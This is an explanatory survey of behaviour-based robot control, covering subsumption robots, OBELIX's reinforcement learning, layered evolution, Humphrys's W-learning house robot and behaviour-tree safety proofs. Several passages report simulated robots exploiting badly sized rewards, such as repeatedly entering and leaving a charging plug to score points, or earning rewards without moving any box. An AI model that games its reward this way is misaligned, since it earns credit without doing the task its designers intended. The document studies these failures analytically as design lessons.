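Brooks measured how much the robot rocked during a 12-second walk over a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high. The figures are standard deviations of the readings from its tilt sensors:

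| Version | Pitch (front to back) | Roll (side to side) |
|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 3.592 | 0.624 |
| With force balancing | 2.325 | 0.451 |
| With pitch stabilisation | 1.921 | 0.458 |

Force balancing reduced the pitching by 35 per cent, and the later version reduced it by a further 17 per cent. When the robot tips forward, its front legs carry more weight, and force balancing responds by raising them slightly, which tips the robot further. Brooks corrected this by adding pitch stabilisation, a layer that switches force balancing off in that situation. He had also added leg lifting and whiskers by then, so they may account for some of the second improvement. The test used only one small obstacle, which makes it a narrow test of walking over rough ground.

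Genghis's wiring included a connection that Allen's lacked, called *defaulting*. It works like suppression, except that a new layer's message gets through only when the older wire carries none. On individual wires, this gave the low layer the precedence that Hartley and Pipitone asked for two years later, but the designer still had to choose the right connection for each wire.

### Learning when each leg should move

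In the 1989 program, the designer decided which legs should lift together. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) had the robot learn this instead. Each leg had a ready-made behaviour that lifted it, swung it forward and put it down, while a balancing behaviour moved the legs on the ground backwards. Each leg behaviour had to learn when to activate.

The robot received two yes-or-no signals. A trailing wheel gave positive feedback when the robot moved forward, and touch sensors under the front and back of its body gave negative feedback when it fell onto them. Every behaviour received both signals and learned from them independently.

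A behaviour first estimates its *relevance*, which is high when being active goes together with positive feedback and not with negative feedback. It counts how often each signal arrives while it is active and while it is not. Suppose a leg behaviour is active in 40 of 100 moments, and the robot moves forward in 30 of those 40 and in 15 of the other 60. The correlation between activity and forward movement is then about 0.49, on a scale from −1 to 1. The behaviour's relevance is this correlation minus the correlation between activity and falls.

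A relevant behaviour may still give mixed results, in which case it tests conditions one at a time to find those that make it *reliable*. Suppose the robot swings its front left leg forward 40 times and falls 20 times. If the middle left leg was in the air for 20 of those swings, and 18 of the falls happened then, the robot fell in 90 per cent of the swings with that leg up and 10 per cent of those with it down. The behaviour adds "middle left leg is down" to its trigger and continues testing other conditions until its results are consistent.

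Genghis learned the alternating tripod gait in about ten minutes when every behaviour tested the conditions in the same order, and in under two minutes with a better-organised search. Brooks had already written this gait by hand, so learning did not make the robot walk better. But it showed that six separate triggers could produce a coordinated gait without a central machine to sequence the legs.

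Falling is a good signal for learning this because it happens almost immediately after the mistake. Mahadevan and Connell point out that the feedback was binary and arrived at every step, so the algorithm never had to work out which of many earlier actions had caused a result. A signal that came only when the robot reached a doorway would have been harder to learn from, since the steps that mattered would be far in the past.

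The method also depends on behaviours that can solve the task once their triggers are right. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot* (1993), Taylor tried the algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot and found that it could not learn to avoid falling altogether. He built the physical robot but ran out of time to test it.

The reason may be the geometry of four legs. A slow-moving robot stays upright if its centre of gravity is above the area between the feet on the ground. A six-legged robot can stand on a tripod with its centre of gravity well inside the triangle. With four legs at the corners of a rectangle and the weight in the middle, lifting any leg leaves the centre of gravity exactly on the edge of the remaining triangle. To be safe, the robot has to shift its body first, and choosing different triggers can't make up for the lack of a behaviour that does this.

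### OBELIX: a fixed order with learned behaviours

At IBM's research centre in 1991, Mahadevan and Connell divided the work the other way round. The designers supplied the behaviours' triggers and priority order, and the robot, OBELIX, learned which action each behaviour should take. Its behaviours, like those of Connell's Herbert, interacted only where their commands reached the motors.

OBELIX was a three-wheeled robot about 30 centimetres across that pushed empty cardboard cartons of roughly its own width around a laboratory. It could move forward, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Each of its eight sonars gave two yes-or-no readings, one for objects 23 to 46 centimetres away and one for objects 46 to 76 centimetres away. An infrared sensor detected an object touching the front, and a high motor current showed that the robot was stuck. This made 18 yes-or-no readings in all, with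 262,144 possible combinations.

In order of priority, the three behaviours were:

| Behaviour | Trigger | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unwedged | The robot is stuck | +1 for getting free and moving forward | −3 for staying stuck |
| Pushing | The robot is pushing a box | +1 for moving forward in contact with it | −3 for losing contact |
| Finding | Always | +3 for moving forward with something near in front | −1 for moving forward with nothing near in front |

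The triggers for getting unwedged and pushing stayed active for five steps after the event that set them off, so if a box slipped to one side, the pushing behaviour had a chance to recover it before the finding behaviour took over.

Unlike Allen, OBELIX had no behaviour for avoiding contact, since it had to touch a box to push it. Its protective behaviour acted only after the robot had got stuck. This avoided the conflict that stopped a robot short of its charging post, but it meant that OBELIX ran into walls. That was acceptable because the robot was slow and the cartons were light.

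OBELIX learned by *reinforcement learning*, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each behaviour kept a *Q-value* for every action in every situation, an estimate of the total future reward if it took that action there. After each action, it corrected the estimate with this rule:

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + *β*[*r* + *γE*(*y*) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)]

Here *x* is the situation, *a* the action and *r* the immediate reward. *E*(*y*) is the highest Q-value available in the next situation, *y*. The number *γ* reduces the value of later rewards, and *β* sets the size of each correction. Suppose an action has a Q-value of 0, earns a reward of 1 and leads to a situation whose best Q-value is 2. If *γ* is 0.9 and *β* is 0.5, the new Q-value is 0.5 × (1 + 1.8), or 1.4. The robot took the action with the highest Q-value 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, so it kept trying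 alternatives.

With five actions, a full table would have needed about 1.3 million Q-values. A learning run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the robot had to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Mahadevan and Connell tried two ways of doing this. The first compressed the 18 readings to 9 and shared each correction among situations that differed only slightly, but never between situations that differed in whether the robot was touching something or stuck. The second grouped situations with similar readings and similar Q-values into clusters.

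### What the box-pushing results show

Mahadevan and Connell report that the learned behaviours performed close to or better than hand-written ones. The finding behaviour learned steadily and did much better than random actions, but not as well as the hand-written version. Random actions also did well at getting unwedged, because moving about soon frees a stuck robot. The hand-written program itself took a random action a tenth of the time, so the comparison probably understates how well it could perform.

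They also trained a single learner to do the whole task without separate behaviours. It received a reward of 1 for each step of pushing and 0 for anything else. The number of steps that each robot spent pushing a box in a 2,000-step run was:

| Learning method | Single learner | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 35 | 72 |
| Sharing among similar situations | 27 | 65 |

Dividing the task at least doubled the amount of pushing, though even the best robot pushed a box for less than 4 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell call the totals low, partly because boxes were hard to detect with sonar. They give one total for each method and do not report how much it varied between runs.

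The two designs also differed in their rewards. The divided learner received rewards for approaching objects and getting free, as well as for pushing, while the single learner received nothing until it had found and pushed a box. Mahadevan and Connell do not describe a single learner with all three rewards, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the layers and how much from the extra rewards. They acknowledge that other ways of dividing the controller might work equally well. The later journal article, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning* (1992), added simulator data to the study of the real robot.

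### What the fixed order made easier

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell found that a fixed priority order between behaviours helped with two obstacles to training robots by reward. Rewards are infrequent, so learning is slow, and it is hard to give the learner a useful record of recent events.

Each behaviour had its own reward, which it could earn soon after acting. A behaviour that can earn its reward within two or three actions learns much sooner than one that needs ten, because the correction rule passes credit back through a sequence of actions gradually. If the reward comes only after ten actions, the first run through the sequence changes only the last action's Q-value, the second run also changes the one before it, and the first action may receive no credit until the tenth run.

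The priority order also made each behaviour's learning problem smaller. The behaviour for getting unwedged controlled the robot only while it was stuck or had just got free, so it never had to learn what to do in other situations, such as approaching a distant box.

The triggers carried some memory. The sensor readings just after a box slipped away could match those from coming across a box while searching. In the first case the pushing behaviour was still in control and could learn to turn back towards the box, while in the second the finding behaviour could learn a different response. The five-step extension worked much like the timer on Herbert's grasp.

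Dividing a task among behaviours limits the situations each one meets, but a behaviour may still need more sensor readings as its own job becomes harder, and each new yes-or-no reading doubles the number of possible situations. Konidaris later criticised Mahadevan and Connell's work for learning directly over the robot's sensor readings, which scales badly.

### What the fixed order prevented the robot from learning

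If the designer had ranked pushing above getting unwedged, and contact with an object were enough to trigger pushing, OBELIX would keep pushing a box stuck in a corner because it would still be touching it. The unwedging behaviour would never run, so it would never gather the experience it needed to improve. More training would make things worse, because the pushing behaviour loses 3 points whenever it breaks contact and would learn to stay in contact.

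The same limit applies when a fixed order is usually right. Because getting unwedged had top priority, OBELIX always abandoned a push as soon as the motor current rose too high, even if one more shove would have moved the box over a ridge in the floor. The robot could learn the best way to get free, but not whether getting free was worth interrupting the push. That choice requires comparing the two behaviours, which the designers had done in advance. A later simulated house robot used learned values to make the comparison.

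Rewarding each behaviour separately can also encourage actions that don't serve the robot's overall purpose. The finding behaviour earned 3 points for moving forward with any object close in front, including a wall. A robot could repeatedly drive up to a wall, get stuck and free itself, and two of its behaviours would earn rewards without any box moving. The designer would notice only by counting the steps the robot spent pushing, which is how Mahadevan and Connell compared their robots.

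Genghis could therefore correct a bad trigger but not a missing or badly designed leg movement. OBELIX could improve a poor movement, but it had no way to correct a bad trigger or ranking. As future work, Mahadevan and Connell proposed learning the movements and when to use them at the same time. This is harder because each part changes what the other should learn. If a pushing behaviour is still clumsy, for example, the robot may learn to use it seldom, and the behaviour then gets little practice.

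In *On Simple Reactive Neural Networks for Behaviour-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pore and Aragon-Camarasa (2020) used two stages to train a robot that picks up and moves objects. They first trained three small neural networks, one each to approach, grasp and retract. The robot then learned when to activate or inhibit each network. A person still chose the three behaviours, so the robot did not learn how to divide the task.

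### Evolving one layer at a time

Togelius's *Evolution of a Subsumption Architecture Neurocontroller* (2004) combines artificial evolution with Brooks's rule of never altering a finished layer. Artificial evolution tests a population of controllers, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the rest. Each of Togelius's controllers consisted of one or more small neural networks. In what he called *layered evolution*, he evolved one network, froze it, added another on top and evolved only the new one.

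His simulated robot had to approach the correct one of two lights in an area with ten obstacles, and it could find out which was correct only by touching one. The first layer steered towards a given light. The second avoided obstacles, and one of its three outputs acted as a switch. When that output rose above 0.5, the second layer's commands replaced those of the first. The third layer learned from feedback which light to approach and passed that choice to the first.

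Obstacle avoidance was therefore the later layer and overrode the goal, which reversed Brooks's usual order. Its trigger evolved along with its steering, whereas OBELIX's designers wrote its triggers themselves.

Togelius compared this method with three others, using populations of 30 controllers and repeating each task ten times:

| Method | Reaching a known light among obstacles | Learning which light is correct |
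|---|---|---|
| One network, evolved on the whole task | No better than chance | Failed |
| One network, with obstacles added later | Failed once obstacles appeared | No result reported |
| Separate networks, evolved together | Good steering and reasonable avoidance | Failed |
| Separate networks, evolved and frozen in turn | Good steering and decent avoidance | Good within five generations |

In the second method, Togelius evolved a single network for 100 generations without obstacles, and it steered well. He then added obstacles and continued for another 100 generations. The robots did not learn to avoid them, and they also lost much of their ability to steer towards the light, even after he removed the obstacles. Because he froze none of the network, evolution could alter connections that already worked.

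Freezing also makes each search smaller. If all the networks are fully connected, the single network for the whole task has 66 adjustable connections, while the first of the three layers has 18, the second no more than 12 and the third 10. Each layer had its own run, so layered evolution had more generations in total. This probably does not explain its success, because the avoidance layer stopped improving after about five generations and the learning layer after about thirty.

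Freezing an early layer also preserves its faults, which later layers then have to work around. Togelius tested whether this mattered by unfreezing the finished networks and evolving them together for another 100 generations, but they did not improve. Allowing new connections between the layers did not help either, and evolution kept fewer of them than chance would have produced. He calls this a weak indication that merging the layers has no benefit.

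The learning layer's solution was simpler than anything Togelius would have designed. In one controller he examined, the layer gave one output until the robot touched the wrong light, then switched permanently to the other. That was enough because there were only two lights and the correct one did not change during a trial. Such a layer could not switch back if the correct light changed a second time.

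His results come from one simulated task that divides neatly into three parts, which he chose himself. He accepts that many interesting problems may not divide like this, and that some layers may be almost impossible to evolve alone. Within that limit, his comparison is stronger evidence for layered learning than OBELIX's, because evolving the same separate networks together failed on the full task.

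### Whether robots still learn this way

Much of current robot learning does not divide skills into separate behaviours. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes the common approach as training one large model to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. All the model's skills share the same weights, so to correct a failure with one unfamiliar object, engineers collect more data, retrain it and check that everything it could do before still works. Togelius's single network had the same difficulty on a far smaller scale when he added obstacles.

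Nie and colleagues propose going back to separate skills. Their system stores each skill as a block with a goal, conditions for using it and a test of success. A general-purpose AI model, GPT-6 Astra, chooses the next block and checks the result, and none of the models needs retraining for a new task. They report an average success rate of 99.9 per cent on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark for robot manipulation, and 92.4 per cent on a version with altered conditions. The blocks resemble Brooks's behaviours in that people can test and replace them individually, but the system has no fixed order of priority, so a wrong choice of block can come from the AI model's reasoning as well as from a badly written trigger.

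## A simulated house robot whose modules bid with learned values

OBELIX learned its movements, but its designers had ranked its behaviours in advance. Mark Humphrys, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, used no preset ranking. In *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), he took from Brooks the idea of several controllers in one robot, each able to drive it alone, and made them compete for control using learned numbers.

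Each module learns Q-values for its own reward, as OBELIX's behaviours did. For each situation, it also learns a number, *W*, that estimates how much reward it loses when another module controls the robot. At each step, the module with the highest *W* takes control.

A reinforcement learner normally uses its Q-values only to find its best action. Humphrys points out in *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot* that these values also show how much the choice of action matters, and so when a module can compromise.

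### The house

In his doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) tested the method on a simulated robot that serves as a security camera, smoke alarm and vacuum cleaner. The house is a grid of 15 by 15 squares with three entrances and two inner walls, which move every 700 steps. People walk through and drop dirt. Fires start at random, on average once every 70 steps, and then spread.

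The robot has to pick up dirt, return to its plug to empty its bag, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and put out fires by moving onto them. It must get close to a person to find out whether they are family. It senses the direction of nearby things but not their distance, and it has no memory. At each step it moves in one of eight directions or stays still.

The robot earns 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It loses 1 point for getting in the family's way, and smaller amounts for every step on which a fire burns or a stranger goes unwatched.

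Humphrys also wrote programs with a fixed order of priorities. The best one dealt with fire first, then people, then a full bag, then dirt, and scored 8.612 points per 100 steps.

### How a module learns its bid

The W-learning robot has eight modules. Five of them seek dirt, the plug, fires, strangers and people the robot has not yet identified. The other three keep out of the family's way, head for open space and follow walls. Each module reads only the sensors that are relevant to its own reward, so the fire module receives the direction of the smoke and whether a wall is in the way, but nothing about dirt.

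The modules learn their Q-values first and then learn their bids with this rule:

*W*(*x*) ← *W*(*x*) + *β*[*Q*(*x*, *a*) − (*r* + *γE*(*y*)) − *W*(*x*)]

Here *a* is the module's own best action in situation *x*, while the reward *r* and the next situation *y* result from the robot obeying a different module. The other symbols have the same meanings as in OBELIX's rule, where *E*(*y*) is the highest Q-value available in *y*.

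Suppose a module predicts a total reward of 1 from its own action. The robot takes another module's action instead, which brings the first module no reward and leads to a situation where its best Q-value is 0.5. With *γ* at 0.6, the value Humphrys used, that outcome is worth 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. If the first module's *W* was 0.1 and *β* is 0.5, *W* rises to 0.4.

The module in control does not update its *W*. Its expected loss is zero, so each update would lower its bid until another module outbid it, and control would keep switching between modules. Bids start at zero or below, because a module that started with a very high bid might never lose control.

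A module loses nothing if another one is doing its job, so its bid stays low. In the best W-learning robot, the module for identifying people rarely needed control, because the module that followed strangers also approached anyone unidentified. This division of labour came from the learned losses, whereas in a subsumption robot the designer decides which layer can leave a task to another.

### A wall with dirt beside it

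A simpler robot with two modules shows when learned bids protect a reflex. The collision module receives a penalty of 10 when the robot hits a wall, and the cleaning module receives a reward of 1 when the robot picks up a patch of dirt. The robot gets only one chance at each patch.

| Situation | Collision module's loss if the robot drives forward | Cleaning module's loss if it turns away | Module in control |
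|---|---|---|---|
| Close to a wall | 10 | 1 | Collision |
| On open floor | 0 | 1 | Cleaning |
| Close to a wall, cleaning reward multiplied by 20 | 10 | 20 | Cleaning |

In the first two rows, the robot behaves as if it had a safety-first priority order, but only where a collision is possible. On open floor, nothing the cleaning module does can cause a collision, so the collision module does not need to bid. The designer does not have to choose a distance at which collision avoidance takes over.

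In the third row, the robot drives into the wall. The larger reward multiplies all the cleaning module's Q-values by 20 without changing their order, so the module still prefers the same actions. But its losses, and therefore its bid, also grow by a factor of 20, and the collision module's bid of 10 is no longer enough. The two bids would be equal at ten times the original reward. The collision module loses its precedence even though the designer has changed nothing in it or its sensors.

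The designer can calculate a penalty large enough to prevent this. A module that earns between 0 and *r* at each step can never lose more than *r*/(1 − *γ*). With *γ* at 0.6, that is 2.5 for a cleaning reward of 1 and 50 for a reward of 20. A collision penalty above 50 would therefore keep the reflex in control near walls whatever the cleaning module learned. Because only the highest bid counts, several goal modules cannot outvote the reflex by combining their support, as they could on Rosenblatt's vehicle. The limit rises with *γ*, and at 0.9 the penalty would have to exceed 200 for the same reward of 20.

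This calculation assumes that the collision module bids its full loss, but its learned *W* may be lower. A module that reads only a few sensors cannot detect which way the others are about to steer, so its *W* averages over everything they do, which Humphrys calls "a crude form of competition". Suppose that when the robot is close to the wall, the other modules drive at it one time in ten and do no harm otherwise. The collision module's *W* then settles at about 1, and a cleaning bid of 2 beats it even when the robot is about to crash.

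### Choosing the reward sizes

In *W-learning with subspaces (test in House Robot)*, Humphrys makes a module stronger or weaker by changing the size of its reward. If the robot neglects a task, the designer raises the reward of the module responsible for it until that module wins control in the few situations where it needs it. If the designer keeps raising the reward, the module wins in more and more situations until it controls the robot all the time.

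The wall-following module earned its reward whenever a wall stayed in the same direction from one step to the next, so standing still beside a wall was enough. Humphrys notes that if this module had a large reward and all the others had 0.001, the robot would stand still within sight of a wall indefinitely.

Humphrys rejects putting every module's bids on a common scale, for instance by dividing them by the spread of its Q-values, because the designer could then no longer strengthen a module by raising its reward. Scaling would also make a module with two possible actions bid exactly 1 whenever it preferred one of them, so a collision module choosing between a crash and a safe turn would bid no more than a cleaning module choosing between two patches of dirt.

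The overall score needs the same care. In an earlier version, reaching the plug earned 1 point instead of 0.1, and the best robot moved in and out of the plug non-stop. It scored 29.590 points per 100 steps, far more than any later robot that did the whole job.

When designers add a layer to a subsumption robot, they decide which wires it can take over. In a W-learning robot, a new module with very large rewards can take over everywhere at once. Humphrys recognised this danger for robots that generate new modules automatically.

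### Other ways to bid

The house robot's modules all choose from the same nine actions, which allows a more exact method that Humphrys calls Negotiated W-learning. The negotiation starts with a random leader whose bid is zero. Each module uses its own Q-values to work out how much it would lose if the robot took the leader's proposed action. The module with the largest loss becomes the leader if its loss exceeds the current leader's bid, and the comparison repeats until no module's loss exceeds the bid.

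Near the wall, if the cleaning module starts in the lead, the collision module bids 10 and takes over. The cleaning module then bids 1, which is too little to regain the lead. The collision module bases its bid on the cleaning module's specific command, so the averaging problem disappears. With eight modules, a negotiation could last at most nine rounds, and in Humphrys's test it took 2.3 on average.

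In a simpler method, which Humphrys calls W=Q, each module bids its highest Q-value. Suppose one module values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values the same actions at 0 and 0.9. Under W=Q the first module wins with 1.1, and the second gets nothing. A method that compares losses instead would choose the second action, because the first module loses only 0.1 from that choice, while the second would lose 0.9 from the first action. The two modules then collect 1.9 together.

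W=Q also works badly for a safety reflex. A collision module that receives only penalties has a best Q-value of 0 on open floor and also beside a wall, because it can still turn away there, so it bids the same in both places. If the designer instead rewards it for every step without a collision, its bid is high everywhere. The family-avoiding module had this second kind of reward. In the best robots, that reward was 0.08 under W=Q and 0.74 under Negotiated W-learning, probably because a larger reward would have let the module dominate under W=Q.

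A conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, compares these methods with three others:

| Method | How it chooses an action | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | One learner handles the whole task | 6.285 |
| Fixed order | A hand-written program ranks the tasks | 8.612 |
| W-learning, limited sensors | The largest learned loss wins | 13.446 |
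| Hierarchical Q-learning | A separate learner picks which module to obey | 13.641 |
| W-learning, all sensors | The largest learned loss wins | 14.871 |
| W=Q | The largest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | The largest calculated loss wins | 18.212 |

The single learner needed a Q-value for each of nine actions in 1.2 million possible situations, or 10.8 million in all. Humphrys used neural networks to estimate them, and rare but important events got lost in the approximation. Negotiated W-learning needed only 1,440 stored numbers, because each module dealt with a small part of the situation.

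### What the scores say about fixed order

Negotiated W-learning scored more than twice as much as the fixed order, but the comparison favoured it. For each of his own bidding methods, Humphrys used a genetic search, a form of artificial evolution, to set the sizes of the eight rewards. Each search ran for 30 generations of 60 candidates, so it could test up to about 1,800 combinations, and it selected them by the same score that appears in the table. He chose the fixed-order program from a range that he wrote himself. He argues that the search was necessary to compare all the methods on one scale, which is reasonable for comparing the bidding methods with one another.

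The programs also moved differently. When smoke came from behind a wall, the hand-written program moved roughly towards it, with some randomness. The learned fire module often moved sideways, which is more likely to reveal the end of the wall. Humphrys did not run the learned modules under a fixed order, so his test does not show how much of the benefit came from better movements and how much from a flexible ranking. Bryson's later results with a carefully developed priority list suggest that a better fixed order might have reduced the difference in performance.

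The house also contains no real test of a collision reflex, because a wall just blocks the robot and the score has no penalty for running into one. The nearest equivalent is getting in the family's way, which loses the robot 1 point, the same amount it gains by picking up a piece of dirt. Humphrys concedes the more general weakness that the score adds up points and so has no explicit penalty for ignoring one of the robot's goals.

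### Values that assume continued control

A Q-value estimates the reward for taking an action now and following the module's own best actions afterwards. In a robot with several modules, another module may be in control after the first step, so each module overestimates the reward it will receive.

The error can make the robot stop completely when it chooses actions by adding up the modules' Q-values. Suppose the robot stands where three short corridors meet, with a patch of dirt one step down each. A separate module handles each patch, the reward for reaching a patch is 1 and *γ* is 0.9. If the robot stands still, each module's Q-value is 0.9, because it is calculated as if the robot will go to that module's patch on the next step. The total is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. If the robot enters a corridor, one module's Q-value is 1 and the other two are 0.81 each, because the robot has to come back before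 it can reach their patches. The total is 2.62, so the robot stands still, and it keeps doing so because nothing changes from one step to the next.

Humphrys described the problem in his thesis and thought W-learning largely avoided it, because it obeys one module at a time and the bids rise as a reward gets closer. With *γ* at 0.6, a one-step delay in getting a reward of 1 loses a module 0.4 if the reward is immediately available and 0.24 if it is one step further away. A module that is close to its goal therefore tends to keep control until it gets there.

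The collision module can still bid too late, because its values are calculated as if it will control the robot at the next step. Two steps from a wall, it calculates no loss from driving forward, since it could turn at the next step, so it makes no bid while there is still room to avoid a contest. If the cleaning module outbids it at the next step, the robot crashes.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars (2003) analysed this flaw for robots that add up Q-values. They report that when each module uses ordinary Q-learning, such a robot performs worse than it could. They fix this by training each module with Sarsa, a learning rule that replaces *E*(*y*) with the Q-value of the action the robot actually takes next. The robot's overall behaviour then becomes optimal for the combined rewards.

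At the junction, standing still earns nothing, so under Sarsa the value of standing still shrinks by a tenth each time the robot does it, until entering a corridor scores higher. A robot that collects all three patches reaches them on its first, third and fifth steps, for a discounted return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47. Waiting a step first reduces this to 2.22. Near the wall, if the cleaning module will win the next contest, the collision module learns that driving forward from two steps away carries a penalty of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it bids against the move a step earlier.

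Even with the repair, the robot's behaviour depends on reward sizes. The robot maximises the sum of the rewards, so if dirt is worth 20 and a collision is worth −10, driving into the wall is optimal. The result also concerns robots that add up Q-values, and does not show that W-learning becomes optimal if its modules use Sarsa.

Sarsa also makes the modules less independent. Under Humphrys's scheme, a module's Q-values do not depend on which other modules the robot has, so he could strengthen or weaken a module by multiplying its Q-values, without retraining it. Under Sarsa, each module's values depend on how often it gets control, so adding a module or changing a reward means retraining the others. Humphrys considered learning values this way in 1997 but preferred to keep the modules separate.

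### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner worked, describes shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that reinforcement creates. For example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend. These thoughts then influence choices in similar situations. Shards resemble Humphrys's modules in that different ones matter in different contexts, but nobody designs them or the rule that decides between them. A designer who wanted to protect a shard against collisions would therefore have no list of modules and no reward sizes to compare. The house robot's scores do not support the theory, because Humphrys built in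 the separate modules from the start. *Shard Theory* (2024), by the pseudonymous ErisApprentice, compares the theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, but the theory does not address top-down influences in the brain, which may make the learning of values less local. Because this comparison concerns people, it does not settle whether artificial systems trained by reward develop shards.

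## Behaviour trees: a fixed order that can be analysed

On Humphrys's house robot, learned numbers decided which module took control, so nobody could read the modules' priorities from the design. A *behaviour tree* keeps the order fixed and shows it in a diagram. Game programmers developed these trees to control computer characters, and roboticists later adopted them. In *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) show how older designs, including subsumption, fit into such trees, and prove under what conditions a tree keeps a robot out of danger.

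### Success, failure and running

A behaviour tree branches downwards from a single root. The nodes at the ends of the branches either act, for example by driving towards a ball, or check a condition, such as whether the ball is in view. The root sends out a signal called a *tick* at a regular rate, and a node runs only when a tick reaches it. It then returns one of three values:

- *Success* means that the action has reached its goal, or that the condition is true.
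- *Failure* means that the action cannot reach its goal, or that the condition is false.
- *Running* means that the action is still under way.

The nodes higher up pass the ticks to their children, always starting from the left. A *Sequence* stops at the first child that returns Failure or Running and returns the same value, so it succeeds only if all its children do. A *Fallback* stops at the first child that returns Success or Running, so it fails only if all its children do.

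Suppose a robot has to find a ball, pick it up and put it in a bin, but somebody knocks the ball out of its gripper on the way. A behaviour tree rechecks the earlier steps on every tick, so the robot detects that the ball is no longer close and approaches it again. In an ordinary finite state machine, the designer would have to write a separate transition from carrying to approaching, and ten states that can all lead to one another need 90 transitions.

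In a behaviour tree, the parent node decides which behaviour runs next, so a designer can replace one behaviour without rewriting the others, provided the new one returns the same three values at the right times. Hartley and Pipitone's aircraft controller had no such interface, and a small change to a low layer meant redesigning the rest.

### Rewriting a subsumption controller as a Fallback

Colledanchise and Ögren treat subsumption as a fixed priority order over controllers that all run at once and signal whether they claim control. Their example has three, in this order:

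1. Stop if overheated.
2. Recharge if needed.
3. Do other tasks.

There is a proof that a behaviour tree can do the same job as a subsumption architecture. The designer places the controllers under a Fallback node, with the highest priority on the left. Each controller returns Running when it claims control and Failure when it does not, and none ever returns Success.

The proof starts with two controllers. The subsumption robot obeys the second only when the first makes no claim. The Fallback ticks its second child only when the first returns Failure, which happens in the same situations. Repeating this step extends the result to longer lists. Three controllers can each make a claim or not, which gives eight combinations. The robot stops in four, recharges in two, does other tasks in one and does nothing in the last.

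The tree keeps the faults of a fixed order as well as its merits. In either version, a robot that is both overheated and low on charge stops to cool down, even if the wait leaves it too little charge to reach the charger.

The order in a Fallback is also as fixed as in the original list. Some game developers saw this as the main drawback of behaviour trees and proposed a *utility Fallback*, which tries the most useful child first. A burglar in a game might prefer to escape when a getaway car is near and to fight when better armed than the police. The proposal scales every utility to between 0 and 1, the kind of common scale that Humphrys rejected because it can hide how much worse a crash is than a missed patch of dirt. It is also unclear how to calculate the utility of a whole subtree, since a Sequence may contain a valuable last step that the robot never reaches.

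### What the priority list leaves out

The proof covers only a plain priority list. In Brooks's design, higher layers could also "influence and suppress the data flow of lower layers", as Allgeuer and Behnke (2018) describe in *Hierarchical and State-based Architectures for Robot Behavior Planning and Control*. On Allen, the avoidance module took the goal heading as an input and adjusted it to avoid obstacles.

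A Fallback passes on the whole command of a single child, so neither ranking of exploring and avoiding reproduces Allen.

A designer could come closer with two Fallbacks. One would take a heading from Pathplan, or from Wander if Pathplan had none, and store it in shared memory. The other would choose between halting, avoiding and retreating, and the avoiding action would read the stored heading. But the tree diagram would not show that the goal affects the wheels through shared memory.

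Allen's earlier layers also kept computing while later ones overrode them, whereas an action in a tree stops when its ticks stop. Brooks meant each layer to have its own processor, so that earlier layers would keep running if a later one crashed. If one program sends all the ticks, a crash in that program stops every behaviour, including the reflexes.

### A trigger that fires in time

The main safety result concerns a Sequence with a protective behaviour on the left and the robot's task on the right. On a drone, the left child might keep the altitude above 1,000 feet (about 300 metres). While the drone is high enough, this child returns Success and the tick moves on to the mission. If the drone sinks too low, the child returns Running and makes the drone climb, and the mission gets no ticks.

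Colledanchise and Ögren prove that such a robot never enters the forbidden region, whatever the task behaviour does, if three things hold:

- The protective behaviour has a set of starting situations from which it always avoids the forbidden region and finishes in a limited time.
- These starting situations surround the situations in which it returns Success, with a margin of width *d*.
- The task behaviour can never change the robot's situation by as much as *d* in one time step.

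Any step that takes the robot out of the approved situations then leaves it in the margin, where the protective behaviour still works. The proof holds even if the task behaviour is full of errors, because it restricts only how far that behaviour can move the robot in one step.

In one worked example, a robot operates within 100 distance units of its charger. Driving back uses 0.1 percentage points of charge per unit, and the protective behaviour takes over when the battery reaches 20 per cent. If the task always uses less than 5 points in one step, the robot turns back with at least 15 points, uses at most 10 on the journey and arrives with 5 or more. With the same tree and trigger, a robot working 200 units away would need 20 points for the journey, and its battery would run flat on the way back.

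A collision reflex has to meet the same requirement. At speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and braking at a rate *a*, a robot needs this distance to stop:

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.2 metres before it starts to brake and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. If the reflex triggers 0.8 metres from an obstacle, 0.6 metres remain after the delay. Braking over that distance reduces the square of the speed from 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.63 metres per second.

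The reflex had top priority throughout and nothing overrode it, so no change to the ranking would help. The designer has to trigger it earlier, brake harder or slow the robot down. With the same delay and brakes, an 0.8-metre trigger works up to exactly 0.8 metres per second:

| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Impact speed with a 0.8 m trigger (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | No impact |
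| 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 2.55 | 1.32 |
| 2.0 | 4.4 | 1.90 |

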